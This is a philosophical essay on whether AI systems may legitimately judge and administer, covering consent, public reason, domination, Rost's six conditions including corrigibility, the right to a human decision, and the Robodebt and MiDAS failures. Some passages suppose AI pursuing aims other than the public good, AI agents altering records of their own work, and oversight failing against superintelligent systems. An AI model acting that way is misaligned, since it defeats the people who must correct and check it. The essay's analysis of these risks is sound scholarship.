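Dahl's worry about virtue still applies to an AI, but in a different form. An AI wouldn't seek personal wealth or favors for relatives, but it could know exactly what would benefit the public and still pursue something else, because its aims depend on how its makers trained it and what its operators tell it to do. The argument about who chooses the elite applies almost unchanged, and may be stronger. Voters can form some view of a human candidate's competence, but they would find it harder to distinguish a system far more capable than they are from one that only sounded capable.

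Shaveko criticises Dahl's arguments and concludes that governing takes virtues and skills that some people inevitably have more of, which casts doubt on the moral case for giving everyone a vote. The premise is plausible, but we would still need a way to identify those people and a reason why everyone else should accept that judgement.

Rule by guardians may also be wrong even if they make every decision correctly. According to Stone, in *Paper*, a short research notice, Sean Donahue argues that common objections to rule by those who know best may not apply to AI, but that such rule would deny peoples the chance of collective moral achievement. If an AI abolished an unjust law, people would not have recognised the injustice and ended it themselves. That seems a serious loss when the change is abolishing slavery or extending the vote, but it is hard to see what anyone loses when a machine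 works out Ruth's earnings.

### The checking problem

The claim that an AI decides better than people do needs a standard for right decisions and a comparison with how people would have decided. If authority rests on results, those under it need some way to assess both. Raz partly agreed. Kirby quotes him as writing that an authority's legitimacy "must be knowable to its subjects", but finds that elsewhere Raz upheld governments whose citizens could not be persuaded that they were legitimate. Raz pointed out that Nazis and religious extremists are among the people we need a government to control. Kirby concludes that Raz can't consistently hold both positions.

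Raz's second position is somewhat persuasive, since a court shouldn't lose its authority because a fanatic refuses to look at the evidence. But with an AI, careful people might have no independent evidence to look at.

A system with a comprehensive record could supply both the standard for judging its accuracy and the comparison with human officials. An accuracy report drawn from the same record would also miss Ruth's cash ferry ticket and confirm that she lives in Spain. If the operator counts an official's decision as an error whenever it contradicts the record, the system will appear to outperform the officials even where they were right. And if the system replaces all the officials, there will soon be no recent human decisions to compare it with.

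An independent audit could help. Officials might pick 1,000 claims at random and investigate each from the beginning, using phone calls and paper documents, without seeing what the system had decided. If they disagreed with it in 60 cases, someone would still have to find out whether they or the system had been right in each. Ruth wouldn't have to do this herself, since Raz allowed people to rely on what others tell them. But she would need a reason to trust the auditors, and they would need evidence from outside the control of the system's operator.

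How much an audit can settle depends on the decision.

| Decision | What counts as right | How to compare the system with people | What may stay in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on an agreed income | The result of a published formula | Redo the sum | Very little |
| Where a claimant lives | The facts, under a legal test | Investigate a random sample with outside evidence | Lost evidence and borderline cases |
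| Which parent a child lives with | The child's welfare | Follow families for years | The meaning of welfare, and how the child would have done with the other parent |

In Viehoff's shoemaker example, someone who can't make shoes can still tell whether they fit. Tax arithmetic is similar. Someone who can't write tax software can still check a bill with a calculator or ask an accountant to do it, and the answer will be the same whatever their politics.

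In a custody case, one parent may offer a settled home and a good school, while the other lives near the child's cousins and shares her religion. Ten years later the child may be happy, but nobody will know whether she would have been happier in the other home. People who value religion and people who value schooling may also disagree about whether she turned out well. They have to judge the system's past rulings by the same moral views that divided them over custody.

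Viehoff allows that a person can sometimes find a better moral judge than himself. If he repeatedly disagrees with someone when deciding in a hurry, then comes to accept her view after thinking it over, he has grounds to trust her next time. A custody system could earn trust this way if parents who had opposed its rulings later came to agree with them. But parents also get used to arrangements they can't change, so their later approval would be weak evidence.

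Authority based on results is therefore easiest to establish for decisions that need the least judgement. For other decisions, working out which result is correct can also take judgement. In the experiments on AI judges, for example, the legally "correct" result was the one that matched the researchers' reading of the law.

### Authority by agreement

Consent can create authority without better results. If two building firms choose an arbitrator who is quicker or more private than the local court but less accurate, each has a duty to accept his decision because it agreed to do so. The same applies to firms that knowingly choose the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator, which has a human reviewer. The duty has limits. John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, held that nobody can authorise a ruler to enslave or deliberately impoverish them. Consent also binds only those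 who give it, so if two parents agreed to let an AI decide where their daughter would live, their agreement would not bind her.

A defendant can't decline to be prosecuted, and Ruth can't take her claim to a rival benefits office. Locke thought that people who stay in a country tacitly consent to its government. David Hume compared them to a man carried onto a ship against his will, whose only alternative to obeying the captain is to jump into the sea. According to Simmons, tacit consent requires everyone to understand that a certain act counts as consent and to know how and when to perform it. Refusing must also not be difficult or carry severe consequences.

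A benefits office might ask Ruth to tick a box accepting automated decisions. Ticking it would clearly signal agreement, but she could not realistically refuse if that meant months without money. Some philosophers reply that promises made to avoid something terrible can still bind, as when soldiers surrender in return for their lives. That may be true of surrender, but it is a poor model for a benefit claim. Ruth's agreement would count only if she could choose to have a person decide instead, about as quickly and at no extra cost.

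Estlund argues that an authority can bind people without their actual consent if it would be wrong for them to refuse it. For example, it would be wrong to refuse a decent jury system in a place with no public system of criminal justice. Someone could make the same argument for an AI tribunal that was far more accurate than the human one, but only if its accuracy were apparent to every qualified point of view, which raises the checking problem again.

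Raz gave consent an even smaller role in government. He thought it could legitimize a regime that almost deserved authority without it, but otherwise added nothing. Some of his critics reply that rulers need a special bond with the people they rule. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could provide one. A company that sells the same judging system to forty countries would have trouble claiming either.

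### Courts that already fail people

Defenders of rule by results can reply that existing courts would fail many of these tests too. Ruth didn't choose her tribunal judge and can't measure how often the judge is right. Properly appointed human judges presided over the courts that convicted the subpostmasters on Horizon evidence. A machine that correctly identified that evidence as unreliable would have helped those defendants far more than a properly appointed judge.

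Caplan made a similar argument against Estlund in *The Bossy Majority* (Cato Unbound, 2006). He wrote that majorities also boss people around, often without knowing better. If a panel of economists stopped voters from imposing a tariff, it would partly be protecting consumers from the majority. Caplan also thought "because I know best", when true, was a much better reason for bossing people around than "because there are more of us".

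People who wait years for a hearing or can't afford a lawyer are harmed if a state rejects a more accurate system on principle, which is a good reason to compare AI with existing courts rather than an ideal one. Some theories of authority allow a state to rule without consent when this is necessary for something morally urgent, such as basic justice. Under such a theory, a state would have a strong case for using an AI if the AI could provide basic justice and human courts could not.

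But when a court fails, its authority does not pass to whoever would do better. If Ruth's tribunal became so unreliable that she no longer owed it obedience, she would not owe obedience to a company with a better model, any more than a badly governed country belongs to its best-governed neighbour. The people responsible for the courts would have a duty to improve them. They might appoint an AI, but they might also hire more judges, pay for more lawyers or give the judges a better adviser.

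The Horizon convictions also show why a claim of better results needs outside evidence, such as Horizon's error log. A system that held the only record and checked its judgments against that record could have counted all those convictions as correct.

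## Must people be able to understand and challenge whoever judges them?

Suppose independent auditors confirmed that the AI deciding Ruth's claim was right more often than any official and had no aim except to apply the law. Many political philosophers would still object if Ruth could not understand its reasons or get its decisions changed. Their objections are strong grounds for keeping an AI judge under people's control but weaker grounds for requiring every judge to be human, and how much weaker depends on what is being decided.

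### Public reason, equality and domination

The American philosopher John Rawls observed that free people will always disagree about religion and how to live. In Rost's summary, he concluded that political power is legitimate only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Those who use that power must be able to justify it with reasons every citizen can assess, which Rawls called public reason. An AI that stopped Ruth's benefit for reasons nobody could follow would fail this test even if the reasons were good.

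A defender of the AI could answer that Rawls meant the test mainly for constitutions and questions of basic justice, not for every benefit letter. Parliament could justify the whole system by citing the audit, and anyone can understand an argument from accuracy. We already trust blood tests on this basis, although few of us know the chemistry. This defence works well for calculations but badly for moral questions, such as how far Ruth's grief excuses a late reply, because an accuracy figure would hide a judgement that citizens want to assess for themselves. Rawls also expected more of courts than of most institutions, and treated a supreme court as the model of public reason.

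The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas focused instead on how people make the law, which he said must come from discussion among free and equal citizens. Rost argues that a superintelligent ruler would fail this test too, because it takes no part in human discussion. This objection matters little if an AI only applies the savings limit that Parliament chose, but a great deal if the AI sets the limit.

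Thomas Christiano argues that democracy has authority because it treats people as equals in a way they can recognise. People disagree about justice and tend to favour the interests they understand best, which are usually their own. Ruth therefore has reason to want more than an assurance that the office treats her as an equal. Suppose her neighbour also has £19,000 but keeps his benefit because an exception covers part of the money. If a tribunal explained the exception, Ruth could argue that it covered her too. If an AI compared the two cases correctly but nobody could follow the comparison, Ruth would be treated equally but unable to recognise it. Published statistics could show whether the system treated similar groups alike, but someone would have to decide which groups were similar.

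The republican objection concerns freedom. Isaiah Berlin held that people are unfree to the degree that others prevent them from doing what they could otherwise do. As *Digital Domination* (2025) explains, republicans think people can be unfree even when no one interferes with them. A slave whose kind master leaves him alone is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. Conversely, a law can restrain people without dominating them if they control those who make it. Philip Pettit, the leading modern republican, requires citizens to have "equally shared control" over the state. Without such control, a benevolent AI judge resembles the kind master. Even if it never judged her wrongly, Ruth might still feel she had to be careful what she wrote to her sister.

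Defenders of Berlin's view can reply that a power nobody will ever misuse takes nothing from Ruth. That would be hard to dispute if the chance of misuse were zero. But an audit can only show how the system has behaved so far, and a new operator or a software update could change its aims. Ruth has good reason to want a safeguard that would still work after such a change.

*Robotic Officials and Freedom as Non-Domination* (2026), a Polish article on automated administration, traces the danger of domination to opacity, unequal power and limited opportunities to contest decisions. Human officials can dominate people in these ways too, but they can also refuse orders. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) argues that a liberal state depends on this ability to resist. A minister who wanted to cut off his opponents' benefits would need the help of many officials,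 some of whom would object or tell a journalist. With an AI, he might only have to change its instructions, unless its makers had trained it to refuse.

### Danaher and the threat of algocracy

Danaher's 2016 article *The Threat of Algocracy* is the best-known statement of the worry about government that people cannot understand. He uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms organise the information behind public decisions and so limit what people can do within it, though humans may still hold every office. He argues that a legitimate procedure must allow people to participate in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy by reducing both participation and understanding.

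Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse, where software assigns each item to any free shelf. Books may sit next to kitchen equipment, and workers can't find anything unless the software directs them. They understand that the system is meant to save space and time, but they can't follow or take over the process. Danaher fears that public offices could end up in the same position by adopting one useful system after another.

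Danaher thinks that if an algorithm selects taxpayers for investigation, they must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses. Knowing that it picks likely evaders isn't enough, but they don't need every technical detail. He thinks even this level of understanding will be difficult to achieve, because companies and governments keep many systems secret, machine-learning systems form their own rules from data, and programmers build new software on top of old software until hardly anyone understands the whole.

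Danaher does not conclude that governments should abandon algorithms. Better tax collection pays for public services, and an algorithm might avoid some of the prejudices of human investigators, though it can also copy them. He considers ways to keep people involved, from human review of the algorithm's work to technology that merges humans with machines, but doubts that any would be enough by itself. A reviewer who can't follow a recommendation, for example, is in a poor position to reject it. In *Legitimacy and automated decisions*, Chomanski (2022) similarly finds that the threat has troubling implications for social justice, but that governments have good reasons to use algorithms to support their decisions.

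Danaher treats participation and comprehension together, but people can have one without the other. Ruth would understand a letter saying that she had £19,000 in her account, but it wouldn't help her if nobody listened to her explanation about the estate. A tribunal that reheard her case could restore her money even if nobody discovered how the machine had gone wrong. For a claimant, being able to challenge a decision often matters more than understanding it. Understanding the reasons is valuable partly because it helps her see what to challenge.

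The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that, with rare exceptions, the powerful can act legitimately only if they can adequately explain their decisions to the people they act for or who authorised them to act. A benefits office acts on behalf of the public, so on this view a private letter to Ruth would not be enough. Voters would also need to know how the office decides claims like hers, or they could not tell whether it was using its power as they had intended.

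### Volkov's objection

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025), Volkov argues that Danaher oversimplifies the problem, because opacity makes a government illegitimate only when it leads the government to violate its obligations and the public's rights. An official who stops Ruth's benefit and refuses to say why breaches a duty he owes her. But Volkov argues that an algorithm does not seem to be subject to such duties in the relevant sense, so the standards we use for human rulers apply to it with less force. If that is right, people who think rule by algorithm is illegitimate will need new grounds.

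This is a good objection to treating software like a secretive official, but it does less to defend a government that uses the software. Suppose an official decided Ruth's claim by tossing a coin. The official would breach a duty to her, even though the coin would not, and so would a department that told all its officials to toss coins. Similarly, Parliament and the department still have their duties to Ruth when they give her claim to an AI. If they choose a system whose reasons they can't give her, they have breached their duty to her.

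Volkov's argument is stronger when applied to a system that no human institution appointed or could dismiss, because there might then be nobody who owed Ruth an explanation. The objections from consent and domination would still apply, since neither depends on the system breaching a duty. But the republican objection from domination would require the system to have aims or to serve someone who does, because something without a will, such as a storm, can't dominate anyone.

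### Opacity and incomprehensibility

Danaher uses "opacity" for any reasoning that people can't follow, and "hiddenness" for the secret collection of their data. Rost uses "opaque" more narrowly, for reasoning that people can't inspect for now because of secrecy or a lack of tools, and calls reasoning "incomprehensible" if they couldn't follow it even with full access.

Rost's example of opacity is COMPAS, commercial software that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult its scores at sentencing, although the developer kept the method a trade secret. The court required warnings about the software's limitations and ruled that a score could not be the deciding factor. One study that Rost cites found that COMPAS predicted no better than untrained volunteers. COMPAS is a fairly simple statistical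 model, so experts could have explained it to the defendant if the developer had published the method.

Abiri, who regards opacity as a defect of legitimacy and not just of engineering, suggests some fairly familiar remedies for when explaining each decision isn't feasible. The operator could publish stable principles stating what the system will and won't do, send short letters giving reasons for serious decisions, and offer a predictable way to have a decision reviewed. These would help Ruth as long as someone could check that the letter described the real reasons. If the reasoning were incomprehensible, the letter would simplify it in a way nobody could check.

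Today's language models fall somewhere between the two. Researchers can pick out some features a model uses, but usually can't explain a whole decision. Better tools might solve this, or might reveal reasoning that no person could follow. Rost thinks we should expect a superintelligence to be incomprehensible, because it would lose its advantage if it had to reason only in ways humans understand.

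People can sometimes check an AI's decision without understanding how the AI reached it, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A superhuman system might search a billion records in ways nobody could reconstruct, find Ruth's ferry ticket, and show it to a tribunal. The tribunal could read the ticket and understand the justification without understanding the search. This works less well for decisions that rest on thousands of weak signals, such as a forecast of how a child will fare with each parent. Courts could reasonably require an AI's decisions to rest on justifications that people can check, and accept some loss of accuracy as a result.

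### Rost's six conditions

Rost combines these concerns into a test for any AI with a role in government. The test has six conditions, and a proposal that fails any of them is inadequate. Three are legitimacy, accountability and non-domination. The others are corrigibility (people can correct the system or shut it down), subsidiarity (a higher authority handles only what lower ones can't) and resilience (the rest of government can carry on if the system fails).

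Rost first applies each condition to an existing institution, where experts know more than the people who supervise them, but not vastly more. The second case is an imagined superintelligent system that does one limited job within a government, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. A constitution limits its powers, and people can override or dissolve the system and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, so the failures do not depend on malice.

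| Condition | Existing example | What Rost finds there | Problem with a limited superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | COMPAS in sentencing | Warnings to judges only partly made up for secrecy | Structural, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Central banks | Legislators can assess results, question bankers and replace them | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Roman dictators | The limits held while others could enforce them | Depends on technical progress, though this is debatable |
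| Non-domination | European Commission | Other institutions can override it, but political contestation is weak | Structural, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | EU "yellow card" | National parliaments can force a review of a proposal but can't block it | Structural, but better design may help |
| Resilience | Financial regulation after 2008 | Reforms added safeguards but left enforcement weak | Structural, but better design may help |

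The four structural failures would persist however engineers built the system. Rost can suggest remedies for two of them. Several systems that check one another would reduce the damage if one failed. Independent reviewers could enforce the limits of the mandate, although they would face constant pressure to relax them. Legislatures might hand over more tasks because the system had done the earlier ones well, or let it exceed its powers in a crisis and approve this afterwards. The EU's yellow card procedure shows how weak a formal limit can be. In 2012 twelve national parliaments objected to a proposed law on the right to strike and take other collective action. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because the proposal lacked political support among governments.

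Rost thinks the problems of legitimacy and domination need new political theory. Public reason requires citizens to be able to assess the reasons for a decision, and nobody has worked out what could replace this if they can't. Republican theorists usually respond to domination by limiting an institution's powers or replacing its staff, but the AI's power would come from the difference in ability itself. A right to override the system would mean little if people couldn't tell when to use it.

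The analysis is most useful on how checks fail together. Legitimacy, accountability and non-domination can make up for one another's weaknesses. If a central bank explains itself poorly, for example, legislators can still see whether prices are rising and appoint someone else. But all three depend on people being able to evaluate what the institution does, so a system far beyond their understanding would weaken them all at once. This could happen well before superintelligence. If the department no longer had anyone who could investigate a claim without the AI, Ruth's letter, her appeal and the minister's report to Parliament might all rely on the AI's own account of what it had done.

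An obvious criticism is that Rost built his conclusion into his premises. His conditions come from democratic theories that require rulers to be understandable and controllable, and his imaginary ruler is by definition far beyond human ability. Rost replies that his test gives varied results for existing institutions, which a rigged test would not do. He also says that each failure may reveal a limitation of the theory as well as a problem with the AI.

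The first reply is weak. All of Rost's existing examples involve either people judging people or fairly simple software, so the variety among them doesn't show that a superintelligence could ever have passed. The failure on public reason follows almost directly from the assumption that a superintelligence's justifications are incomprehensible, and it might avoid that failure by producing reasons that people can check. The second reply is better because it makes the conclusion conditional. Anyone who accepts public reason and non-domination must either reject such a ruler or revise those theories. Someone who cares only about results need not accept either theory, but Rost points out that a radically superior system might be the only one able to tell whether the results were being measured well.

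### Judges who could be in the dock

None of these arguments requires the judge to be human, since an AI that gave checkable reasons and remained under effective control could satisfy them. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) do argue for human judges in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*. They say that in a democracy, the people who judge should also be liable to be judged. A juror who convicts someone of theft could one day be tried for theft by another jury. Citizens then judge one another as part of ruling themselves. An AI judge has no liberty to lose, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson suggest that we will be ready for AI judges only when AIs can be defendants too.

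This could explain why a jury's verdict seems to have a standing that an expert's report lacks, even when the expert is more reliable. But existing courts only partly meet the ideal. The judge who hears Ruth's appeal is well paid and unlikely ever to claim Universal Credit, and a man who rules on an abortion case can never be in the position of the woman before him. These judges could exchange places with the parties only in the sense that the same laws apply to everyone.

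In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role reversal matters because it serves further ends, which an AI judge might achieve in other ways. For example, human judges may need to know that they could be judged themselves to deter them from cruelty, but an AI might not. The legislators who wrote the law would still be subject to it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi is not enthusiastic about AI judges, however, since he also denies that language models decide cases for legal reasons.

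A later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez 2023), argues that role reversal makes mercy possible and that mercy can't be automated, even in principle. Whether this is right depends on what mercy is. If it means giving lighter sentences in the right cases, a machine might learn to do it, even though the models in Katz and Zamir's experiments were poor at making exceptions. If it means that one person who could have been in the defendant's place chooses to spare another, a machine can't show it, however lenient its sentences are. A defendant facing ten years in prison might reasonably care about the difference, but Ruth would probably not mind whether a person or a machine corrected an arithmetical error in her favour.

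### A right to a human decision

A less demanding idea is that an AI may decide, as long as a human can review the result and has the last word. According to *The right to human decision*, the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some version of it.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four possible justifications for such a right. Human decisions might be more accurate across the population. The person affected might have an interest in taking part and in giving and receiving reasons. The state might owe everyone a reasoned decision about them as an individual. Machine decisions might also harm society more widely. Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right. He also finds human and machine decisions less distinct than they seem, because people design the systems and choose what those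 systems predict, which makes the dispute largely about when humans take part.

Huq retells a case that seems to support having a human decide. Catherine Taylor of Arkansas lost federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it. But human control can also make matters worse. Flint, Michigan, used a machine-learning tool to predict which homes had dangerous water pipes, then stopped using it in 2018 under pressure from residents. The Atlantic reported that the share of excavations that found pipes to replace fell from about 70% in 2017 to about 15% the next year.

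Huq would usually give people an enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a human one, and this right would also deal with discrimination, privacy and due process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* welcomes the proposal and suggests that the public may one day demand decisions by AI. In statistics, a system is well calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the claims it rates as 90% likely to be fraudulent really are. Calibration is valuable, but the other 10% of those claims come from honest people, and the system's overall quality doesn't clear them. Ruth would also struggle to enforce the right, since she would need data about thousands of other claimants to show that the system was badly calibrated.

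Huq's argument therefore allows an appeal to a human, even if it doesn't justify having a human make the first decision. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) counts appeal to a human judge as an important safeguard, alongside the right to be heard. Huq also limits his case for machine decisions to those made in large numbers with plenty of past data, such as welfare and bail decisions. He excludes many matters that courts settle at trial. Language models can now draft judgments in such cases, but this doesn't supply the past outcomes needed to test them.

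### Reasons and the dignity of the judge

Northon Salomão De Oliveira, a Brazilian lawyer, wants a stronger requirement for courts. According to Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he argues that a court's power to bind people depends on reasons about their particular case that a human judge has written and can defend. He thinks pattern-matching systems can't supply these reasons because they produce correlations. This is convincing for a COMPAS score, which compares an offender with other people. It is less convincing for a language model, which can cite Ruth's bank statement and answer her argument about the estate. The better part of his argument is that someone must be able to defend the reasons. Razmetaeva similarly says in *Artificial intelligence and the end of justice* (2024) that people can always talk to a human judge and find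 out the basis of a decision. In practice, a losing party can rarely question the judge and must rely on the written reasons. Ruth could question a chatbot for as long as she liked, but she couldn't be sure that its answers described how it had decided.

A human may sign a ruling without having done the reasoning behind it. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) discusses a plan in Nevada to let AI draft rulings on unemployment benefit appeals. The system would read the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a decision, which a human referee would sign or revise. The stated aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. In five minutes, a referee can check that a draft makes sense, but probably can't reread a long transcript to see what the draft left out. If the referee disagreed, the agency would investigate the discrepancy. These investigations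 could improve the system, but they could also lead busy referees to agree just to avoid the trouble.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Dignity of the Judiciary*, Tamez and Symons worry that relying on AI could diminish the social dignity judges have because of their role. They set aside the dignity every human being has, since technology can't take it away. People respect judges partly because they weigh evidence and give reasons, and judges who leave this to AI may lose both the skill and the respect. They therefore want AI to support judges' reasoning without replacing it.

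Judges' loss of status is not a strong objection by itself. Tamez and Symons accept that it can be good for some social roles to lose dignity, and courts exist for the people who use them. Judges' loss of skill matters more to Ruth, because if they can no longer work through a case without AI, her right to appeal to a judge is worth much less.

### How fair people find AI judges

Experiments generally find that people prefer human judges. The legal writer David Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, mentions research on a "human-AI fairness gap", the tendency to see human judges as fairer. In 2022 the legal scholars Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia reported two experiments in which laypeople rated fictional proceedings and, with everything else equal, thought human judges fairer. The gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing or gave a decision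 that was easier to interpret, and in some circumstances people rated an AI proceeding as no less fair than a human one. They preferred human judges more because they expected accurate and thorough decisions than because of specifically human qualities.

Gizem Yalcin and four colleagues, also in 2022, reported two experiments with 1,822 participants and a separate meta-analysis covering 3,039. Participants recognised that algorithms would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted human judges more and were more willing to go to court if a human would decide. Their trust in algorithms was especially low when a case was emotionally complicated. Nobody in these studies stood to lose a home or an income, so real litigants might react differently. For example, someone who has waited two years for a hearing might prefer an algorithm because it is faster.

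Such results matter to governments because people are more likely to obey courts they consider fair. But these results don't show whether an AI court has the right to decide. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises writers on automated decisions for invoking legitimacy without drawing on philosophical work about it, and for confusing it with other standards for judging power. Perceived fairness is especially easy to confuse with legitimacy because people often call an unfair court illegitimate. But people can consider a biased court fair because it favours them.

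A hearing makes a decision fairer if the evidence and arguments can change it, but it may make people feel better even if nothing they say can. An office could test whether evidence changes its system's decisions by giving the system pairs of claims that are identical except that one includes proof that the money belonged to someone's estate. If the decisions never differed, Ruth might leave the hearing mistakenly feeling that what she said could have made a difference.

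## Who answers when the system is wrong?

Even if Ruth wins, her appeal may not reveal why the mistake happened, and the office may repeat it with the next claimant. Accountability requires finding the cause and making someone answer for it. In past failures of automated government, accountability came years late, and largely because officials had left documents that investigators could read. AI agents that can alter the record of their own work could deprive investigators of that evidence.

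### An actor and a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or an auditor, that can question the actor and judge its conduct. In an earlier chapter (2005), he writes that the actor usually starts by giving the forum data about its tasks, results or procedures. The forum therefore has to see what happened before it can demand a justification and decide what the consequences should be.

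An institution can pass one of these tests and fail another. A department might publish all its error rates but never have to defend them. A minister might answer questions in parliament every week about decisions whose records nobody outside the department has seen.

Software makes it harder to say who the actor is. A department can retrain a program or switch it off, but that prospect doesn't make the program careful the way fear of dismissal makes an official careful. The consequences therefore have to fall on one or more of the many people and organisations involved, including the minister who approved the system, the officials who ran it and the company that built it. Each can blame another, which political scientists call the problem of many hands. British benefits law avoids part of the problem by requiring an officer to be responsible for the computer's operation, but it doesn't guarantee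 that the officer will be penalised for a mistake.

### How Robodebt worked

Australia's Robodebt scheme is one of the best-documented failures of automated administration. The Department of Human Services devised it to recover supposed overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year, and the social services minister proposed it as a budget measure in 2015, according to the summary of the final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

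A computer compared the income people had reported while on benefits with their annual income in tax records. If the two didn't match, the department asked the person to explain the difference. If they didn't reply, or couldn't document their earnings, the system divided the annual income by 26 and assumed they had earned the same amount every fortnight. Officials called this income averaging. The system then recalculated their benefit and demanded that they repay anything they had received above the new amount.

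Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the tax year, then stopped work, began a course and claimed a benefit for the other half. She correctly reported no earnings while on the benefit. Averaging her annual income of A$13,000 would give A$500 for every fortnight of the year. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the system would calculate that the department had overpaid her by A$175 in each of 13 fortnights. It would bill her for A$2,275, although she owed nothing.

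Income averaging works only if a person's income hardly varies. Peter Whiteford, a social policy scholar who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits don't work standard full-time hours, and that the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. Averaging could also hide real overpayments, because a person who earned most of their money while claiming would appear to have earned less in those fortnights than they did.

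Robodebt also reversed the burden of proof. Previously, officers usually treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and sometimes asked an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, in some cases with payslips more than five years old. Someone whose former employer had closed might have no way to do this, even though the law required the department to have a proper basis for the debt.

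Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, Mortgage Business reports.

### Three years of public criticism

The formula was simple enough to check with a calculator, and people did. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, recounts that the scheme was already being heavily criticized in public by the end of 2016, but that the government kept it going for almost three more years. Although the public could see the faulty rule, they could not see that lawyers in the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that using averages in this way would be inconsistent with the law.

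People also challenged their debts successfully. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the lower tier of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled against the use of averaging in many cases. The department didn't appeal, though an appeal might have produced a ruling that bound it in every case, and the tribunal didn't normally publish decisions at that level. The department could therefore recalculate one person's debt and keep using the same formula on everyone else without ever having to justify it.

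The watchdogs didn't force it to, either. The legal blog barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) records the Royal Commission's damning comments about the offices of the Information Commissioner and the Ombudsman. The scheme began to collapse only in November 2019, when the government stopped relying on averaging alone and conceded in the Federal Court that one woman's debt was invalid.

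### What the inquiry changed

A new government set up the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme in August 2022. The commission obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and questioned 115 witnesses over 303 hours, according to the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", in findings that Prime Minister Albanese quoted in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

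Repayment had begun earlier. The judge who approved a class-action settlement in 2021 found that the government had collected about A$751 million from some 381,000 people. The government refunded that money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million, after the victims' lawyers reopened the case with evidence uncovered by the Royal Commission.

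Those consequences fell mostly on taxpayers. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had together breached the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It could penalise only those who still worked for the government, so it could not sanction the former heads of the department.

Michigan made a similar mistake with unemployment benefits. Between 2013 and 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, spread workers' quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter and flagged possible fraud when the result didn't match what they had reported. It sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer used, and it could treat a failure to reply as an admission. When the state reviewed about 22,000 fraud findings that the system had made without human involvement, it reversed 93% of them. Some people had already paid penalties of four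 times the alleged debt. In 2022, Michigan agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

People could follow the reasoning both systems used, so making the software easier to explain would not have prevented either failure. A comprehensive record might have helped more, since a system with every payslip would not have needed to average. But any remaining gap in the data would have caused the same trouble, because both governments expected people to disprove the assumptions built into the software.

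### A judge's immunity

People can at least sue a government department. In the United States, they generally can't sue a judge over a ruling, and in August 2026 a federal court in Nevada held that this applies even if the judge allegedly let AI make the decision.

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself, claimed that the judge in his divorce case, Mari Parlade, had relied entirely on AI. Yona explains in *No Can Sue* that the judge had denied five of his motions together as frivolous because they lacked a phrase that the local rules required. Phillips replied that the phrase was there, but not in capital letters. He inferred that a program had searched for the capitals and that no human had read the result. This is weak evidence, because a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake. According to the US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause*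 (2025), his suit was also at least his tenth federal case arising from state court proceedings, and he had won none of them.

The court dismissed his claim without deciding whether the judge had used AI. It reasoned, as quoted in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies* (Berman, 2026), that judges lose their immunity only if they act in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction" or if the act isn't judicial. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned a case before this judge, and nobody alleged that the events took place outside her chambers. Berman, a practising lawyer, adds that no fact in the decision supports the allegation that she used AI.

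On this approach, immunity depends on the kind of act, not on how much thought the judge gave it. Some acts are not covered. A newsletter from the Institute for Justice, an American public-interest law firm, describes a Michigan judge who locked up a visiting student for falling asleep and then put her through a fake trial. A federal appeals court refused the judge immunity. Unlike Phillips, the student had no case before the judge and was there on a vocational programme.

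Immunity protects a judge's independence of mind, since a judge who could be ruined by lawsuits might favour whichever party was likelier to sue. That is a good reason for immunity, but it does little to justify protecting a judge who left the whole decision to a machine. The Nevada ruling also does not settle whether the company that supplied the machine would be immune.

### What an appeal still offers

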